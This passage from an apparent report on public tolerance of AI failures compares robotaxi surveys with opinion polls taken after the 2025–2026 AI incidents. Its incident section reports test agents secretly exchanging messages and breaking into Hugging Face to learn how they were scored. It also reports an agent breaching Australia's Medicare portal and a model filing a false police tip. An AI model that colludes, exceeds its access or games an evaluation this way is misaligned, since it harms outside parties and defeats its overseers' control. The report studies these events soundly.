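Self-selection alone could account for the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders in Batur and Pendyala's data. About 7% of their 8,567 respondents had ridden in a robotaxi, and about 25% were comfortable riding alone. About 20% of the comfortable respondents had ridden, compared with fewer than 3% of the others. Even if no ride ever changed anybody's mind, the survey would give these results if people who were already comfortable were about eight times as likely to try a robotaxi. That is believable, since few people pay for a ride that frightens them. Riders are also disproportionately men, people aged 25 to 44, graduates and people with high incomes, and those groups are generally more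 comfortable with driverless cars.

Riders are also too few to determine national opinion. In Pew's figures, about seven in ten of the people who are very comfortable with driverless cars have never been in one.

Self-selection cannot explain the change in San Francisco, however. GrowSF polled voters whether or not they had ridden, and too few voters can have moved in or out of the city within two years to produce a swing of that size. People there changed their minds, possibly because of the cars' reliability, their familiarity or the departure of Cruise.

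Differences between cities are harder to interpret, because companies choose where to operate. Kothari reports that 52% of people living in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, a higher share than elsewhere. But Waymo has mostly opened in large cities, and the Marist Poll found that 31% of people in big cities were very likely to try a self-driving taxi, compared with 13% in small cities and 9% in rural areas. Many of those big-city residents had no robotaxis nearby, so at least some of the higher support in Waymo's service areas probably existed before the cars arrived.

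Familiarity and perceived success are hard to separate, even in principle. Someone who has passed a hundred Waymos without incident has become used to them and also has some evidence that they are safe. The evidence is weak, since a hundred ordinary cars would usually pass without incident too, but people may find it more persuasive than a published crash rate.

Experience does not seem to reduce the demand for oversight. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four Americans wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI, and as many wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. People who had ridden in a driverless car were just as likely to want both, although they were about three times as likely to trust AI-powered transport. A Texas poll reported by Fox 26 Houston in June 2026 similarly found that people supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger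 safety standards and more accountability from the companies. These results fit the idea that tolerance depends partly on how accountable the operator is, and they suggest that supporters of the cars would not necessarily object if a regulator restricted their use.

### Ridership

Riding in a robotaxi costs money and exposes the passenger to its risks, so ridership is a useful check on what people say about driverless cars. Waymo provides nearly half a million paid rides a week. Its driverless cars covered 13.5 million miles in San Francisco in 2024, up from 70,000 in 2022. More than four-fifths of the 271 million miles it had reported by September 2026 came after 2024, a period that included the power cut and the school bus violations.

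These ridership and mileage totals are weaker evidence of public tolerance than they seem. Waymo adds cars and expands to new cities, so its ridership would grow even if demand in each neighbourhood stayed the same. Mileage includes trips with nobody on board. A few regular customers can also account for many rides. In Los Angeles County, 5% of residents had used a driverless service in the previous year, compared with 28% who had used a service such as Uber or Lyft.

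People may also ride for reasons that have little to do with crashes. Among women in the Los Angeles survey, 21% considered driverless services safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for rides with a driver. That advantage could attract customers who have no confidence in the software's driving. It may help explain why YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it. Rising ridership therefore does not show that the wider public has become more tolerant.

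Ridership data from around the time of an accident would be more informative. If Waymo published weekly rides per available car in each city, researchers could see whether demand fell after a crash and how long it took to recover, as Barnett did with airline traffic after the DC-10 crashes.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The best test would follow the same people from before robotaxis reach their city until a year or two afterwards. Philadelphia would suit it, because Waymo was still testing there in July 2026 and had not begun to carry the public. Researchers would ask each person how safe the cars are now, how safe they will become, whether the city should allow them and whether the person would ride. They would also record how often the person saw the cars and whether they rode in one. Each explanation predicts a different result:

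| Explanation | What the interviews should show |
|---|---|
| Perceived success | Support rises only among people who come to think the cars are safe, including people who never ride |
| Familiarity | Support rises among people who often see the cars, even if they think them no safer |
| Self-selection | Future riders are more favourable before the service opens, and riding does not change them |

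Interviews alone could not rule out other differences between riders and non-riders. Offering free rides to a random half of the participants would solve this problem. If the offer raised support in that half, counting the people who declined, the rides must have changed some minds. A second experiment could show a random group the crash rates from the IIHS study. If believing in the cars' success makes people tolerate them, those who learn that Waymo has far fewer injury crashes should become more willing to allow the cars and remain so after the next accident.

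The last part matters most for the wartime thesis, because nobody has yet interviewed the same residents before and after a serious robotaxi crash. California's freeway order of November 2026 offers a smaller opportunity for a before-and-after comparison. The Chronicle and GrowSF both have recent San Francisco figures from before the order, and either could repeat its question.

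## Public opinion after the AI agent and chatbot incidents of 2025 and 2026

Robotaxis crash on particular streets, so researchers can compare the people who live there with people elsewhere. Chatbots and software agents are not tied to particular places, and most people learn of their failures from the news, if at all.

### The incidents and the official responses

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility. Other families have brought similar suits against OpenAI and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. If the allegations are true, the chatbots' replies contributed to these deaths, which makes them harm caused by AI.

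The best-known agent incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and many of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been looking for information about how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

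A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam, but the police objected that it took two months for anyone to detect and report it, Fortune and The Business Times reported in October 2026.

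California could suspend Cruise's permits in a day, but a company needs no such permit to release a chatbot or an agent, so the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. It alleged that the break-in at Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit can take years, and the company can usually keep operating in the meantime. As in the robotaxi cases, a company also restricted itself when Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

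### What pollsters asked in 2026

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys for the website Our World in Data. He left out polls that anyone can sign up to answer, because their samples can be badly biased. In all five surveys, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. The size of the gap depended heavily on the question. The table shows this for four of his surveys and two other polls, a YouGov poll (2026) and the September survey in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

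| Poll, 2026 | What it asked about AI | Negative | Positive | In between or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 6–9 March | Its effects on society | 47% | 16% | 27% equally positive and negative |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | More harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives | 55% | 34% | No middle answer |
| Gallup, 4–11 May | More harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% equal amounts |
| Pew, 22–28 June | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% | 37% equally |
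| Quinnipiac, September | Same as in March | 53% | 34% | 13% no opinion |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | No middle answer |

The positive share ranges from 9% to 42% across polls, mostly because some pollsters offered a middle answer and many people took it. Nearly all strong opinions are negative. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. In Pew's surveys, concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026, although Pew had slightly changed its introduction to the question.

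Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in many other countries. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

### The same question before and after July

Showing whether the agent incidents changed opinion requires a question that a pollster asked in the same form before and after July 2026. Roser's five surveys cannot show this because their wording differs and only the Ipsos survey took place entirely after the break-in.

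Quinnipiac's question about day-to-day life is a better test. The share who expected more harm than good from AI was 55% in March and 53% in September. If the September sample was about as large as March's 1,397 people, the true change was probably between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3. The incidents may therefore have made a few people more negative, but opinion did not collapse.

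This comparison has several weaknesses. A break-in at a site for software developers may not affect what people expect from AI in their daily lives, even if it alarms them. Other events between March and September, including the midterm campaign and AI company leaders' calls for a slowdown, may have offset the effect of the incidents. The Philadelphia tip did not become widely known until October, so the September poll could not measure any reaction to it. Quinnipiac asked about AI in general, where the spillover seen in experiments on algorithms should appear, but the published results do not show how many respondents had heard of any incident.

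Public opinion of AI had worsened well before the AI agent incidents made news. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that Quinnipiac's figure for expected harm from AI rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in May 2026, close to the 40% of 2023. The first lawsuit against OpenAI over a suicide falls within both periods, so the chatbot cases may have contributed. Fear of job losses is at least as plausible a cause. Trend figures from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) show that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026.

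*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of the 2,140 adults polled by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 24–28 September thought AI was developing too quickly. This view was already common before the summer's incidents, as three polls from earlier in the year gave similar results (Fox News, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*; Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026; YouGov, May 2026).

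| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January (registered voters) | 60% | 30% | 6% | |
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May | 71% | 27% | 2% | |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | |

Among Pew respondents who did not answer "not sure," 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly, a larger share than in the AP-NORC poll seven months later. The four pollsters asked slightly different questions, so the lower figure does not show that the public had relaxed, but the polls give no sign of a surge in alarm after July.

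Australia could provide a cleaner test than the United States. Almost everyone there depends on Medicare, and the government learned of the breach at a known time. A pollster who had asked Australians about AI before the news broke could repeat the question and compare the change with that in a country the breach did not affect, such as New Zealand.

### Whether people follow their party

The gap between Democrats and Republicans seems to have widened over the same months. In YouGov's May poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, a 9-point gap. In the AP-NORC poll the figures were 76% and 54%, a 22-point gap. Pew's question about concern and excitement showed a 7-point gap in June. In September, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks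 of AI were very serious, a 24-point gap.

Between the earlier and later polls, President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and argued against slowing its development. Berinsky's theory of wartime opinion predicts the widening gap between the parties, since it holds that a party's supporters follow the leaders they trust. The gap could also have widened because Republicans weighed Trump's argument that a slowdown would give China an advantage and found it persuasive. The polls asked different questions, so part of the widening may come from the wording.

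Liberals and conservatives had already been diverging over a longer period. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry in 2023. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. Both groups had access to news of AI's failures and advances, so that news cannot explain the difference by itself.

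But leaders' influence has limits. After Trump's remarks, most Republicans still thought AI was developing too quickly, and only 31% of all adults approved of his handling of the issue. About eight in ten Americans considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Labow's figures for the two parties on that point were similar.

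### More use and less approval

More than a billion people use AI, and Americans took it up quickly while their opinion of it was falling. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four adults used chatbots every day, and that more adults expected AI to have a negative effect on them than a positive one.

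Part of the explanation is that some of this use is not voluntary. NORC found that the share of people who never used AI at work fell from 58% to 45% in the same months, and some of the new users probably had employers who expected it. People can also find a tool useful and dislike its effect on society. In the Ipsos survey, described in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 50% called AI good for them personally and 42% called it good for society.

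In the United States, people who use AI view it more favourably than people who do not. In March, YouGov found that 62% of Americans who had seen AI used but had never used it expected negative effects on society, while 4% expected mostly positive ones. But the pattern reverses between countries. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

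Both findings can be true, because countries differ in much besides their use of AI. People in rich countries may feel they have more to lose, and their jobs may be more exposed to AI. The difference between American users and non-users may also be due to self-selection, as with people who choose to ride in robotaxis. More use will therefore not necessarily make the American public friendlier to AI, and so far it has not. Adults under 30 were the most negative age group in the Ipsos survey, with 65% calling AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

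Many people are also both concerned and excited about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, as reported in Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026), 80% were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% must have been both. Usage is therefore poor evidence of tolerance, as robotaxi ridership was.

### Whether people count AI's successes as their own

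AI has been a great technical success. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis published in December 2026, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Public opinion had not improved by October, as it should have if tolerance followed technical success, although some of the most striking results came after these polls.

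CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances but more pessimistic than optimistic overall, and that most worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. In the Ipsos survey, only 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier. About as many, 33%, saw a high risk of human extinction, and 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs.

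The wartime thesis assumes that the public shares the aim of the war. An American who opposed the invasion of Iraq could still hope that it would leave a stable government behind. But some people fear AI because they expect it to succeed. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry about AI is job losses, including his own. He imagines self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. His fear depends on the trucks working well, and the more safely they drive, the more likely those job losses become.

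This may be why expected job losses and expected harm rose together while AI models were improving. Technical progress is a reason for tolerance only to people who expect to benefit from it, and many doubt that AI companies intend them to benefit. In another CBS News poll, large majorities named gaining power and replacing human workers among the companies' top motives for encouraging people to use AI. In September, 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said, "The industry needs to give people a reason to welcome AI."

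People may still want a human involved when AI performs better and they would benefit personally. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes a question about reading medical scans from Quinnipiac's March poll. Even if AI had proved more accurate than people, 81% wanted both an AI and a human doctor, 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only AI. This preference may be rational, since a doctor might catch some of the AI's mistakes. It suggests that many people, like the prostate patients, welcome accurate AI as help but object to it working alone.

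The polls cannot show how much any of this matters to people. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken just before the summer's incidents. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. People who do not rank a danger among their main concerns may tolerate a good deal of harm from it, whatever they tell a pollster. By late September, 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026), but people can hold that preference and still vote on other issues.

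### What votes against data centres measure

Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, has appeared in votes as well as opinion polls. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict their construction, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

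Most of the stated reasons for these votes concern the data centres themselves, so the votes are not a clear measure of opinion on AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed having an AI data centre in their community. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) lists the main reasons as electricity costs, water use and noise, which people might also raise against an aluminium smelter. Texas Scorecard gives figures of 72% for electricity costs and 64% for water use.

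A Politico poll, cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, found that 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. The poll resembles the wartime surveys that raised the number of deaths until people said no, except that the cost was money, which the respondents would pay themselves.

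Attitudes to AI probably matter too. Someone who saw a large benefit in the technology might well pay $5 a month for it. In the Ipsos survey, about two-thirds of respondents opposed building new data centres anywhere in the United States. Local noise and water use cannot explain this, though fear of higher electricity prices might. Even more opposed building them in their own communities, and the difference roughly measures how much opposition depends on living nearby.

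These disputes are close to the original meaning of social licence. A data centre, like a mine, takes something from the people around it and sends most of the benefit elsewhere, and local people can obstruct it. The votes are good evidence that many communities have withheld their licence from the buildings, but weak evidence about tolerance for accidents, because none of the main reasons people gave for opposing data centres involved an AI system making a mistake. To separate opposition to AI from opposition to the buildings, a pollster could describe the same building to everyone, telling a random half that it would run AI and the other half that it would store bank records.

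### Who should prevent the harm

Even after agents had broken into Hugging Face, people worried more about human misuse of AI. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so. Independent safety standards for AI companies had 86% support, even if they slowed development. Asked about the pace of development, 47% wanted the companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

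The demand for safety existed before the agent incidents and outside the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment like the one on intervention in Esor, respondents chose between two proposals at a time for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed to promote innovation or protect safety, put government or technology companies in charge, and applied nationally or internationally.

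People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This was about four times the preference for government over companies, or for international over national rules. The safety preference appeared in every country, though in China it was not statistically significant. Preferences about who should be in charge varied more:

- Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese people preferred government.
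- Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies.
- Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

For AI in the workplace, respondents as a whole did not clearly prefer either government or companies.

People who saw AI as riskier or less predictable preferred safety more strongly, but whether they leaned left or right made no difference. This contrasts with the American party gap of 2026, which may have grown after the experiment or may be specific to the United States. The experiment does not directly measure tolerance for accidents, because every proposal was a form of regulation and none mentioned an accident.

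After an AI failure, the response people get differs from the one they want. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. The database had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents as responses. Only five of these were official statements that a developer or operator had volunteered about its own system, and those gave little detail about what it would change. Most of the rest recorded what victims, lawmakers and others did, or quoted companies that were answering journalists and often blamed someone else.

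Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and operated the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents with no known developer or operator made up 9% of the total and 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). After students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates in 2023, parents organised and legislators promised new laws. Richards and colleagues think people demanded action there partly because the victims had no company to hold to account.

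The response also seemed to depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but opened a formal investigation within a month when the injured party was another organisation. The evidence is thin, because the database relies on English-language news and a few volunteers who choose what to add, and Richards and colleagues call the pattern tentative. The agent incidents of 2026 fit it, however. They harmed a technology company, a government health scheme and a police department, and each led to an outside investigation, a public rebuke or a lawsuit by a state. The families who sued over suicides had to go to court themselves.
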